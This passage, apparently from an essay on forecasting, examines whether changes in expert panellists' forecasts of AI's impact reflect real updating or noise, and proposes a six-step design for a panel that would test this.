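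We can also compare how much the panellists' forecasts moved with how much their uncertainty implies they should move. If a Bayesian adds up the squared changes in her expected value from now until the answer is known, the total should on average equal the variance of her current forecast. The experts' average forecast has a variance of about 1.5, and an individual's is on average smaller, because part of the spread in the average forecast comes from disagreement between people. Since 26% of the panellists moved by more than one level, the average squared change was at least 0.26. That is over a sixth of the expected total, in about a twentieth of the time until the end of 2040. Either those nine months brought an unusual amount of news about AI's long-run importance, or many of the large moves were noise.

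We can't tell which from the two surveys alone, or whether the people who moved had reacted to the right things. Someone who stayed within one level may have learned nothing, learned several things that balanced out, or correctly revised her forecast by a small amount. The question is also about AI's impact in 2040, so the answers give no direct evidence about dates. LEAP asked its AGI question for the first time in 2026, and only a repeat will show how individual panellists revise their dates.

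### A panel built to test updating

Zhang and colleagues suggested following larger samples for longer. An organiser could test whether experts update correctly by making a few additions to a panel like LEAP.

1. Recruit a few hundred people and give each a permanent code that links her answers. If a typical person's log-odds change by about 1 between surveys for reasons unrelated to the news, detecting an average update with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 takes around 115 people. The 49 in the 2019 panel were too few.
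2. Ask for the probability of the milestone by the end of the same calendar years every time, such as 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2100.
3. Keep the definition, the answer format, the examples and the neighbouring questions the same. If a definition has to change, put both versions to random halves of the panel in that round.
4. Before each survey period, choose several results due within months, and collect a forecast of each result and forecasts of the milestone conditional on it.
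5. When someone changes her answer, ask what changed it. She should be able to choose between new evidence, a new way of thinking about old evidence, a correction to an earlier mistake and a different reading of the question.
6. Put the main questions to a random part of the panel again within a few days, without showing people their first answers.

Asking the same forecasters again after a few days measures the noise in their answers. If the standard deviation of the changes were 0.88 of a level on LEAP's scale over nine months and 0.70 over a few days, the variances would be 0.77 and 0.49. Lasting changes of opinion would then account for a variance of about 0.28, or a standard deviation of 0.53. If the nine-month and few-day standard deviations were nearly equal, most of the apparent updating would be noise. A repeat after only a day or two may understate the noise because people remember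 their answers, so the organiser could vary the gap from three days to two weeks and leave out anyone whose gap contained major AI news.

For each person and each calendar year, the organiser should calculate the change in odds and compare it with that person's earlier conditional forecasts before averaging the results across the panel. Publishing the linked answers without names would let others repeat the calculation with a different rule for zeros or a different way of pooling.
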